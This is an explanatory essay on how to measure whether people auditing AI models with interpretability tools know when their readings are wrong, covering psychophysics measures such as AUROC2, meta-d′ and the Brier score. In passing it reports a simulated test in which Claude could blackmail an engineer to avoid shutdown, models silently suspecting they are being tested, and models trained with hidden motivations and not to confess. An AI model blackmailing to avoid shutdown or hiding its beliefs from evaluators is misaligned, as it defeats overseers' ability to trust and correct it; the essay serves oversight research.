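# Measuring whether overseers know when their reading of model internals is wrong

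## What it means to know when a reading is wrong

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Its tools turn a model's internal activity into something a person can inspect, such as an image, a score or a text. Overseers, meaning people who judge whether a model is safe or behaves as intended and whose judgement affects what happens to it, now use these tools when they audit models before release. A reading is a claim an overseer makes, based on a tool's output, about what the model's internals represent or do. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a person's confidence is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. Some readings are wrong, and an overseer with this sensitivity can tell, at least roughly, which ones to act on and which to check again. Psychologists have long measured metacognitive sensitivity in tests of perception and memory, but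 interpretability researchers have seldom measured it.

Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The researchers applied it to a simulated safety test in which the company's model, Claude, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If Claude does not resort to blackmail, that is reassuring only so far as it would behave the same way outside a test, and recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are in one. Even in runs where Claude wrote nothing of the kind, the tool produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." An overseer who sees that output might conclude, with 80% confidence, that Claude took the scenario for a test without saying so.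 On another run, the overseer finds no such sentence and concludes, again with 80% confidence, that Claude is not hiding a suspicion. Is the overseer's stated confidence any guide to whether the reading is right?

Overseers will probably have to make more judgements like this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes Anthropic's growing interest in monitoring internals to the worry that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down. But many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

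### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and converts the result back into words. The intermediate lists, called activations, hold whatever the model has computed up to that point, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at the raw numbers.

Feature visualization comes from work on networks that classify images. A program gradually adjusts a picture until one chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible, and a person then guesses from the picture what the unit detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the current research programme partly to a series of such studies that began in 2017.

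A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. For example, they might collect activations from honest and dishonest statements and train the probe to tell the two apart. The probe can then score any new activation. Early probes detected simpler properties, such as sentence length. A high score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

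A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *DECODE* (2026) gives the usual total as 16,384 to 262,144 features. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Different labelling models often write contradictory labels for the same feature.

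Natural language autoencoders don't use a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, the finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

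### Four separate questions

People can easily confuse four questions: whether the tool is faithful, whether the reading is right, how confident the overseer is, and whether the overseer is more confident when the reading is right.

A tool is faithful if its output corresponds to what the model's internals really represent or do. None of the scores above guarantees this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder compares vectors, not claims, so a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. A sparse autoencoder feature can have a clear meaning to a human reader but play no causal part in the model's computation, which Barez and colleagues list among the classic pitfalls. Several explanations may also fit the same data equally well but diverge on new data, a problem that *The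 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats as the common root of many failures in the field. This problem remains even in careful work. Barez and colleagues recount how one team reverse-engineered small networks trained on a piece of abstract algebra, a second team argued that the account was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

An overseer's type 1 performance is how often their readings are right, and it depends on the person as well as the tool. Suppose the description of the blackmail run is accurate, and the model did represent the scenario as contrived. An overseer who concludes that the model refrained from blackmail *because* of this has added a causal claim that the description did not contain. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that written descriptions of activations almost always mentioned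 both a behaviour and the part of the prompt responsible for it. However, the descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true causal claims examined, so the reader has to infer the link.

An investigator can also have accurate evidence and still fail to reach the right conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave auditing tools to an AI agent and found that tools which surfaced accurate evidence when tested alone did not always help the agent reach the right conclusion. It underused some tools, had trouble telling signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Because the investigator was an AI agent, the result only suggests that people may have the same problems. A reading can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the tool. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which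 a natural language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

An overseer's confidence is the number they state, which reflects partly the evidence and partly habit. Given the same evidence, one person may say 95% and another 65%. A general tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of accuracy, is called metacognitive bias.

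Type 2 performance is how well a person's stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe it as a correspondence between accuracy and confidence from one trial to the next. It therefore cannot be measured from a single reading. If an overseer was 80% sure and turned out to be right, we still do not know whether they would have been less sure had they been wrong. Skill at the task does not guarantee good type 2 performance either. The introduction to *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder* notes that people can do very well or badly at a task without realizing it.

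### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Imagine two overseers, Anna and Ben, who examine the same 20 test runs. For each run, they judge whether the model believed the scenario was a test and say how sure they are. Suppose somebody knows the true answers, and Anna and Ben each get 14 of the 20 right.

| Overseer | Stated confidence | Readings | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
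| Ben | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Anna and Ben have the same average confidence, 70%. Both are also perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. Anna's 70% readings are right 70% of the time, and Ben's 90% and 50% readings are right 90% and 50% of the time. But Anna's confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. A simple measure, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls discrimination, is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Anna's discrimination is zero. Ben averages about 76% when right and 57% when wrong, so his is 19 points.

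Now give their employer enough time to re-examine ten of the runs. Ben's ten 50% readings contain five of his six mistakes. Anna's confidence offers no guidance about where to look, and ten of her readings picked at random would contain three mistakes on average. Telling Anna to be more modest would not help either, because 60% on everything is as uninformative as 70% on everything. And if Ben fell into the habit of adding ten points to every number, he would be overconfident, but the gap between his right and wrong answers would still be 19 points. (Subtraction is a crude measure. Psychophysics has better ones, which take account of how hard the task was and how freely a person uses high numbers.)

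### The ground-truth problem

The columns for right and wrong answers in that table are hard to fill in, and in the blackmail case nobody can. Anthropic's researchers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether a description of it is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model's suspicions about being tested cannot be checked directly either, because its underlying beliefs are unobservable.

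They could still check the tool across many inputs by comparing those that the model was more or less likely to take for tests and seeing whether the descriptions changed accordingly. The descriptions contained signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations, and rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic made the signs rarer. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, but it doesn't show which of the readings in that 26% are correct, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether they were right to be surer of one reading than of another.

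For deception, it is unclear even what the right answer is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. They focus on strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may mislead its owner without trying to create a false belief, because it has only learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have only learned to produce those answers. It is also unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest statement.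 An overseer who was 90% sure that one of these models was deceptive could be right under one definition and wrong under another, so any measure of metacognitive sensitivity would depend on the definition used.

Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though there may be one in the other 70%. They recommend that reports state how much the analysis covered, so that readers don't take "we found none in this part" to mean "there is none". An overseer who concludes that there is none may see no contrary evidence for a long time, and so has little chance to learn that their confidence was misplaced.

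Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools are most needed where no other method can check the answer, and that the lack of a check makes it hard to know how far to rely on them. Researchers face this problem too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write of their own team at Google DeepMind that it is "easy to fool ourselves". They had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing how much a better score mattered, and they now want research to use tasks with objective feedback.

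Experimenters usually get such feedback in one of two ways. The first is to ask for a prediction about something measurable. Nobody can look up what a unit "means", but anyone with access to the network can feed it an image and record how strongly the unit responds. An experimenter can therefore show people a feature visualization, ask which of two new images will activate the unit more and how sure they are, and check the answer by running both images through the network. The ground truth is exact and easy enough to obtain for hundreds of trials. But predicting activations is very different from judging whether a model is hiding something.

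Karvonen and colleagues came somewhat closer by asking an AI agent to predict how models would behave. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent had to state the probability that edits like this would change what a model did, and none of the three tools the researchers tried improved on reading the transcript alone. They scored how well the agent's probabilities separated true claims from false ones, which is type 1 performance. Measuring whether the agent was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong requires a different calculation.

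The alternative is to audit a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a hidden behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they used natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% without them. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. *Pando* (2026) uses models that follow a known decision tree, so every prediction about their behaviour can be checked against an exact answer.

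Auditing a model with a planted behaviour is much closer to an overseer's real work, and confidence is easy to add. The auditor names a behaviour and says how sure they are, and the experimenter checks the answer. In the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent instead submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them matches. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it doesn't attach a confidence to any particular guess. A test of overseers would also need some models with nothing planted in them, since otherwise "this model is hiding something" would always be right.

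It is less clear how far results with planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Narrow training tends to leave conspicuous traces. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret, where an auditor can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviours usually have an ordinary cause somewhere in the prompt, so nothing stands out. An overseer who had learned from planted cases to be confident when something odd appeared might find that cue of little use with natural behaviours. Planting a behaviour also does not settle questions of motive. Smith and colleagues point out that establishing what a specially trained model believes or intends is about as difficult as it is for an ordinary model.

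### Trust in a tool and confidence in an answer

Trust in a system is a standing attitude: how far a person is willing to rely on a tool, or on the model under examination, across all the occasions when they might use it. Confidence in one's own answer belongs to a single judgement. An overseer may think highly of natural language autoencoders and still give a particular reading 55%, because the telling phrase appeared in the description of one word and in none of those around it. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true.)

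Confidence in a single reading can also rise without any change in trust in the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the written descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English beside answers left in the original language, which gave them good reason to be more confident in this reading.

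Because the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes and try to corroborate what they find "before fully trusting them". This is sensible, but it applies the same caution to every description and does not identify which ones are wrong.

A questionnaire that asks people once, at the end of a session, how much they trust a tool can't measure whether they know which readings are wrong, because it gives only one number per person. That number may be too high or too low given the tool's actual record, but it is the same for right and wrong readings. An overseer whose confidence in each reading comes only from general trust in the tool ends up like Anna, with 70% confidence in every reading.

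## How psychophysics measures the link between confidence and accuracy

The difference between average confidence when right and average confidence when wrong was enough to separate Anna from Ben, but it also depends on how widely a person spreads their confidence ratings. An overseer who only ever says 60% or 70% cannot score more than 10 points, even if every reading they rate at 70% is right and every reading they rate at 60% is wrong. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates stimuli to what people perceive, have developed measures that depend much less on how a person uses the confidence scale.

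A made-up example illustrates most of these measures. Two overseers, one using tool A and the other tool B, each examine 200 test runs and judge whether the model believed it was being tested. They rate their confidence in each reading as high, medium or low, and someone else knows the true answers.

| Tool | Readings | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 90 | 40 | 20 | 150 |
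| A | Wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| B | Right | 120 | 20 | 10 | 150 |
| B | Wrong | 38 | 8 | 4 | 50 |

Both overseers are right 75% of the time. The one with tool B reports "high" confidence for 79% of readings (158 of 200), compared with 50% for the one with tool A. With tool A, 90% of the "high" readings are right, 73% of the "medium" ones and 44% of the "low" ones. With tool B the figures are 76%, 71% and 71%, so that overseer's "high" readings are only slightly more likely to be right than the "low" ones.

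### Correlating confidence with accuracy

The simplest approach is to treat "medium" and "low" as one category and count four kinds of reading: right with high confidence (a), right with lower confidence (b), wrong with high confidence (c) and wrong with lower confidence (d). The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between being right and being confident:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

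This gives 0.35 for tool A and 0.04 for tool B.

Memory researchers have more often used the gamma coefficient, which works with any number of confidence levels. It uses every pair of one right and one wrong reading, except pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the number of these pairs in which the right reading had higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong one did, divided by the total number of these pairs. For tool A, gamma is (4,600 − 900) / 5,500, or 0.67. For tool B, it is (1,520 − 1,220) / 2,740, or 0.11.

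Both coefficients rank the tools correctly here, but metacognitive bias can distort them. Suppose an overseer gets 750 of 1,000 readings right and says "high" for 372 of the right ones and 47 of the wrong ones. The next month, with equally good evidence and the same accuracy, the overseer is more cautious and says "high" for only 93 right readings and 4 wrong ones. (These counts come from the signal detection model explained below, changing only the overseer's standard for saying "high".) Phi falls from 0.27 to 0.16, which could be read as a loss of insight, while gamma rises from 0.62 to 0.79, which could be read as a gain, although only the overseer's caution has changed.

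In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large sets of perception experiments. When Rahnev recoded the confidence ratings to make people look more confident, phi rose by 0.81 standard deviations and gamma fell by 0.61. Fleming and Lau warn that a researcher who compares two groups with gamma may mistake a difference in bias for a difference in sensitivity.

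### The type 2 ROC curve

An analyst can use a type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to relate confidence to accuracy without choosing a single threshold for high confidence. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The analyst computes both rates at each possible threshold and plots them against each other.

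If only "high" counts as confident, the overseer with tool A has a type 2 hit rate of 90/150, or 0.60, and a false-alarm rate of 10/50, or 0.20. If "medium" counts as well, the rates are 0.87 and 0.50. Joining these two points to the corners of the plot gives a curve well above the diagonal. For tool B, the hit and false-alarm rates are 0.80 and 0.76 if only "high" counts, and 0.93 and 0.92 if "medium" counts as well, so both points lie almost on the diagonal.

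The area under this curve is AUROC2. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when every right answer carries more confidence than every wrong one. As Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain, it is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This makes it easy to compute by hand, with ties counted as half:

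AUROC2 = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Each tool has 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs. The result is (4,600 + 1,000) / 7,500, or about 0.75, for tool A and (1,520 + 2,380) / 7,500, or 0.52, for tool B. The overseer with tool B is very confident, but that confidence does little to distinguish correct readings from wrong ones. Tool B would still have scored higher on a questionnaire about how sure people felt.

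Fleming and Lau describe AUROC2 as free of bias, because someone who becomes more or less willing to say "high" moves along the same curve. This is true of the complete curve, but a coarse scale gives the analyst only a few points, and joining them with straight lines cuts off part of the area. In the example of the overseer who became more cautious, the scale had only two confidence levels, so AUROC2 fell from 0.65 to 0.55 although the underlying curve never changed. Rahnev also found that AUROC2 rose by about half a standard deviation when ratings shifted upwards. A finer scale reduces this problem. The problem doesn't explain the poor result for tool B, where even the "low" readings were right 71% of the time.

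### d′ and the ideal rater

AUROC2 also depends on how hard the task is. To work out how much, we need a model of how the same evidence produces both answers and confidence.

In signal detection theory, each test run gives the overseer noisy evidence, x, that the model believed it was in a test. x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +d′/2 when the model did believe this and −d′/2 when it didn't, so d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The overseer answers "yes" whenever x exceeds a criterion, c, which is high for someone who is reluctant to say "yes".

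The analyst can recover both quantities from the hit rate (the share of "yes" answers when the truth is yes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of "yes" answers when the truth is no):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the model believed it was in a test in 100 of the 200 runs, and each overseer had 25 misses and 25 false alarms. Each overseer's hit rate is 0.75 and false-alarm rate is 0.25, so d′ is 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35, and c is 0.

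Confidence enters the model as distance from the criterion. Evidence far above c makes for a confident "yes" and evidence just above it for a hesitant one. If the overseer says "high" whenever x exceeds a further cutoff, k, then among the "yes" answers:

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give an example with d′ = 2, which means that the average evidence x is two standard deviations higher when the truth is yes than when it is no. The observer answers "yes" when x exceeds c = 0 and is confident in that answer when x exceeds k = 1. When the truth is yes, x exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and exceeds 1 in 50%, so 0.50/0.84, or 59%, of the correct "yes" answers are confident. When the truth is no, x exceeds 0 in 16% of cases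 and exceeds 1 in about 2%, so only 14% of the mistaken "yes" answers are confident. By symmetry, the same percentages apply to correct and mistaken "no" answers.

Varying k traces out the whole type 2 curve, which otherwise depends only on d′ and c. So once we know how well a person tells the two kinds of run apart, we can use the model to calculate how well an ideal rater, who bases confidence on exactly the evidence behind the answer, would separate right answers from wrong ones.

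Researchers tried applying the formula for d′ directly to the type 2 rates, but the formula requires normal distributions of equal width. The evidence behind right and wrong answers isn't distributed this way, because the criterion cuts each distribution in two. In the example of the overseer who became more cautious, this "type 2 d′" rises from 0.88 to about 1.0 even though the overseer's insight hasn't changed.

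### Why easier tasks raise AUROC2

The model gives the AUROC2 that an ideal rater without any preference for "yes" or "no" can reach at each level of accuracy:

| Accuracy | d′ | AUROC2 of an ideal rater |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.86 |

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) gives an intuitive reason why AUROC2 depends on task difficulty. On a hard task, people often have to guess, and they can't tell their lucky guesses from their unlucky ones, which pulls AUROC2 towards 0.5. Easier tasks involve fewer guesses. Someone who performs at chance is right only by luck, so even perfect self-knowledge would not raise their AUROC2.

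In the three perception data sets Rahnev analyzed, AUROC2 was an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest.

This matters for comparisons between interpretability tools, because a better tool usually makes readings more accurate. Suppose overseers with a new tool are right 90% of the time and have an AUROC2 of 0.75, while those with an old tool are right 75% of the time and have an AUROC2 of 0.71. An ideal rater would reach 0.86 with the new tool and 0.71 with the old one. The overseers with the new tool therefore make far fewer mistakes and have a higher AUROC2, but they use less of the available evidence when they judge which readings are mistaken.

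### meta-d′ and M-ratio

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduces a measure called meta-d′. It is the d′ at which an ideal rater would have produced the confidence ratings that the person gave. Because d′ determines the ideal type 2 curve, meta-d′ can be estimated from the person's observed type 2 curve.

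To find it, the analyst first computes the person's real d′ and c from their answers alone. Next comes a trial value of meta-d′, along with trial cutoffs between the confidence levels. The formulas above then predict how often each rating should appear among right and wrong answers of each kind. The analyst compares these predictions with the observed counts through the likelihood:

L = ∏ P(rating y | truth i, answer j)ⁿ

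The product runs over every combination of rating, truth and answer, and n is the number of times that combination occurred. The fitting procedure adjusts meta-d′ and the cutoffs to make L as large as possible. It keeps the person's preference for "yes" or "no" fixed at its observed value, so it fits only the confidence ratings.

Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, an analyst can divide one by the other:

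M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones as well as an ideal rater's would at the same level of task performance. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the answers is lost by the time the person rates their confidence. Researchers call the M-ratio metacognitive efficiency to distinguish it from metacognitive sensitivity, which is affected by the difficulty of the task.

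The table for tools A and B doesn't split the ratings between "yes" and "no" answers. Assuming an even split, the best-fitting meta-d′ is about 1.85 for tool A and 0.27 for tool B. Since d′ is 1.35 for both, the M-ratios are about 1.4 and 0.2. When rating confidence, the overseer with tool B uses roughly a fifth of the evidence available for the readings themselves.

A value above 1 can be a valid result. The model assumes that all 200 runs were equally hard. If some had blatant signs of suspicion and others had almost none, the overseer could be sure of the easy ones and unsure of the hard ones. Their confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model allows. The value can also exceed 1 when people notice a mistake after answering, or draw on a hunch that did not affect the answer.

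### Few readings per person

Fitting meta-d′ requires a lot of data. With three confidence levels, the fit must estimate four cutoffs as well as meta-d′, and someone who examines 40 runs may have no responses for several combinations of rating, truth and answer. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, but this can distort the result.

Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, offers a hierarchical Bayesian method instead. It estimates everyone in a group at once and assumes that their efficiencies come from a common distribution:

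log(M-ratio of person s) ~ Normal(group mean, group spread)

The method starts with a broad prior distribution for the group mean and updates it with everyone's counts. An estimate based on few trials is uncertain, so it moves towards the group mean, while one based on many trials changes little. The method uses the logarithm of the M-ratio so that doubling and halving count as equally large changes. It works with the raw counts, so empty cells don't need padding.

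Fleming tested this on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratios were known. The standard methods, which fit each person separately, often misestimated efficiency with fewer than 100 trials per person when the task was hard or the confidence cutoffs were extreme. With fewer than about 200 trials, they also produced too many false positives, wrongly reporting that efficiency differed from its true value. HMeta-d kept these false positives under control down to about 50 trials per person. It also recovered true efficiencies of 0.5 and 1.5, so its estimates didn't just reflect its prior. At around 20 trials, however, every method overestimated efficiency when d′ was high.

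The method also shows how uncertain each estimate is. Fleming reanalysed an experiment on judging which of two patches contained more dots, with 19 healthy people and 7 patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex. The estimate for the patients was lower and much less certain, but the 95% interval for the difference between the groups still excluded zero. An experiment with a small number of expert auditors could use the same approach to compare two tools. It would be less informative about any particular auditor, because each individual estimate depends partly on the others. For the same reason, running an ordinary t-test on the individual estimates would be invalid, because the test assumes they are independent.

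### How far M-ratio can be relied on

M-ratio is not entirely independent of type 1 performance, although it became the standard measure of efficiency largely because people believed it was. In a collection of experiments with 6,912 participants, Guggenmos found that M-ratio fell slightly as d′ rose, and that the decline was steeper with hierarchical estimates. Simulations suggest that this may happen because people add noise when they turn evidence into a rating, in which case dividing by d′ no longer removes the effect of difficulty exactly. Rahnev also found a small decline in M-ratio, of 0.18 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, compared with a rise of 2.3 for AUROC2. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it produced a larger decline, of 0.58.

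Some of the relationship between task performance and M-ratio may be real. Guggenmos points out that people who are good at a task could also be better at judging themselves, or could have less attention left for judging themselves. In either case, a measure that showed no relationship would be wrong. M-ratio also becomes unstable near chance performance, where d′ is close to zero. Even among people with at least 400 trials and reasonable accuracy, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

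Reliability is a more serious concern for anyone who wants to rank overseers. Guggenmos divided each person's trials into two halves and found that their M-ratios correlated at 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 trials. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but Rahnev prefers the term split-half because both halves came from the same experiment. Using data from one condition at a time, Rahnev got correlations above 0.83 with 100 trials. Agreement between M-ratios from different days was much lower. In 70 people tested on six days, it was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 is perfect agreement.

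AUROC2 and similar measures were more stable across days, but perhaps only because they depend on accuracy, which is itself stable. The evidence on retesting comes mainly from one data set. Even so, it would be unwise to certify that an overseer has good insight from one session's M-ratio. A comparison of two tools used by the same people is easier to justify, because it depends on whether each person's score changes with the tool, not on whether people keep their rank from day to day.

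Mixed difficulty also inflates M-ratio, as it may have done for tool A. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, mention this as a problem for experiments that adjust the difficulty as they go along, since people can use difficulty as a cue to their confidence. Psychologists want to exclude that cue when they are trying to isolate a mental capacity, but an employer deciding which readings to check again would benefit from an overseer who knows which runs were hard. Still, two tools' M-ratios are not comparable if one tool is tested on runs of varied difficulty and the other on runs of uniform difficulty.

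The model's assumptions about noise are harder to check. It assumes two normal distributions of equal width, which are convenient and often fit perception data well, but nobody has shown that they describe how an overseer weighs a feature label or a paragraph about an activation. If the widths differ, the data can look as though the person has more insight into their "yes" answers than their "no" answers, and a real difference in insight can look like a difference in widths. Maniscalco and Lau showed with simulations that either model can fit data generated by the other. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, a web page with code for the method, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless the experiment provides a separate way to estimate them. The page also has code that calculates meta-d′ separately for each answer.

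That version may be useful for overseers, because they have to judge both presence ("the model is hiding something") and absence ("the model is hiding nothing"). In *I know that I know*, Polyanskaya (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 48 people learned sequences of syllables, sounds or shapes and then judged whether test sequences had been among them. For sequences that had occurred, confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones, but for most of those that had not, confident answers were more often wrong. Polyanskaya concludes that metacognition fails when people judge an absence.

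This conclusion seems too strong. People were generally more confident when they answered "yes", which is the wrong answer for a sequence that hadn't occurred. That tendency alone could produce the reversal. When Polyanskaya sorted the data by answer instead, people were more confident in their correct "no" answers than their incorrect ones for spoken syllables, although not for environmental sounds. So insight into "no" answers is probably weaker in some tasks, but it doesn't disappear. An overall M-ratio might not reveal such a difference, and an overseer with good insight into the problems they report might still have little insight into the cases where they report none.

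Researchers also can't tell from a low M-ratio alone what caused it. The overseer may base their confidence on poorer evidence than their answers, or may keep shifting their standard for saying "high". Rahnev would eventually like the field to move to models that represent these processes explicitly. One measure based on such a model, meta-noise, estimates how much noise people add when they set their confidence. It did about as well as M-ratio overall, and bias affects it in the opposite direction, so a result that appears with both is more convincing. But none of the 17 measures clearly outperformed M-ratio, and Rahnev still recommends it as the default for two-choice tasks, preferably alongside others.

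Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs fewer assumptions. Dayan objects that M-ratio usually gives no credit to a person who can distinguish finer levels of confidence, and that there is no reason to expect real ratings to fit the model. The alternative, meta-I, is the amount of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once we learn the confidence rating:

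meta-I = H(accuracy) − H(accuracy | confidence)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. When 75% of readings are right, the uncertainty is 0.811 bits per reading. With tool A, it falls to 0.690 bits on average once we know the confidence rating, so meta-I is 0.121 bits, or 15% of the original uncertainty. With tool B, it falls by 0.001 bits, or about 0.2%. The calculation uses only accuracy and confidence, so it works for any number of possible answers. However, meta-I depends on type 1 performance, and correcting for that as M-ratio does requires the signal detection model again. Meta-I also doesn't distinguish between being more confident when right and being more confident when wrong, so someone who was reliably more confident when wrong would score well.

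### Calibration and the Brier score

None of these measures tests whether readings given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. AUROC2 uses only the order of a person's confidence ratings, so it would stay the same if an overseer replaced 50%, 70% and 90% with 97%, 98% and 99%. Calibration, in turn, doesn't measure whether confidence is higher for correct readings than for wrong ones, as Anna's 70% for every reading showed.

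The Brier score combines both qualities. For each answer, take the stated probability, f, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The average over all answers is the Brier score, and lower is better. Anna's is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.17. Fleming and Lau describe a way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O = a(1 − a)

C = (1/N) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − aⱼ)²

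R = (1/N) Σ nⱼ(aⱼ − a)²

Here a is overall accuracy, N is the number of answers, and nⱼ and aⱼ are the number and accuracy of the answers given with probability fⱼ. O depends only on a. C is calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. R is resolution, which is larger when accuracy varies more across the stated probabilities.

For Anna and Ben, O is 0.21 and C is zero. Anna's resolution is also zero, while Ben's is 0.04, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. If Ben added ten points to every number, C would rise to 0.01 and his score to 0.18, but his resolution would stay at 0.04.

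Suppose that the overseers with tools A and B meant 90% by "high", 70% by "medium" and 50% by "low". The Brier score is 0.156 for tool A and 0.206 for tool B. If they had said 75% for every reading, both would have scored 0.1875. So varying their confidence improved the score of the overseer with tool A and worsened the score of the overseer with tool B.

A person with a poor Brier score may still be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau describe a person who is right 60% of the time and reports 90% confidence whenever they are right and 80% whenever they are wrong. Their confidence separates the answers perfectly, so AUROC2 is 1, but their Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 they would get by saying 60% every time. An employer who knew this pattern could correct for it by treating every answer given with 80% confidence as wrong. In a less extreme,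 real example from Steyvers and Peters, the language model GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions although its AUROC2 was 0.78.

The Brier score treats all errors alike, however harmful a wrong approval might be. But it is suitable for collecting credences, because people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

### Credences on open-ended findings

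Many audits ask for an open-ended claim rather than a choice between two options. An auditor may write "this model flatters users to keep them talking" and give the claim a credence of 70%. Because the auditor could have written countless other claims, there is no pair of distributions to separate and no false-alarm rate. Without these, d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio are undefined.

AUROC2 is a better choice here than M-ratio. It needs only a confidence rating for each finding and a verdict of right or wrong, and Rahnev notes that it works with continuous scales, whereas M-ratio requires the analyst to sort percentages into bins. The Brier score and its components can then show whether the credences match how often the findings are right. Because AUROC2 still depends on how hard the findings were to make, a report should give accuracy next to it and avoid comparing auditors whose accuracy differs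 widely. There is no accepted equivalent of M-ratio that would remove the effect of that difference.

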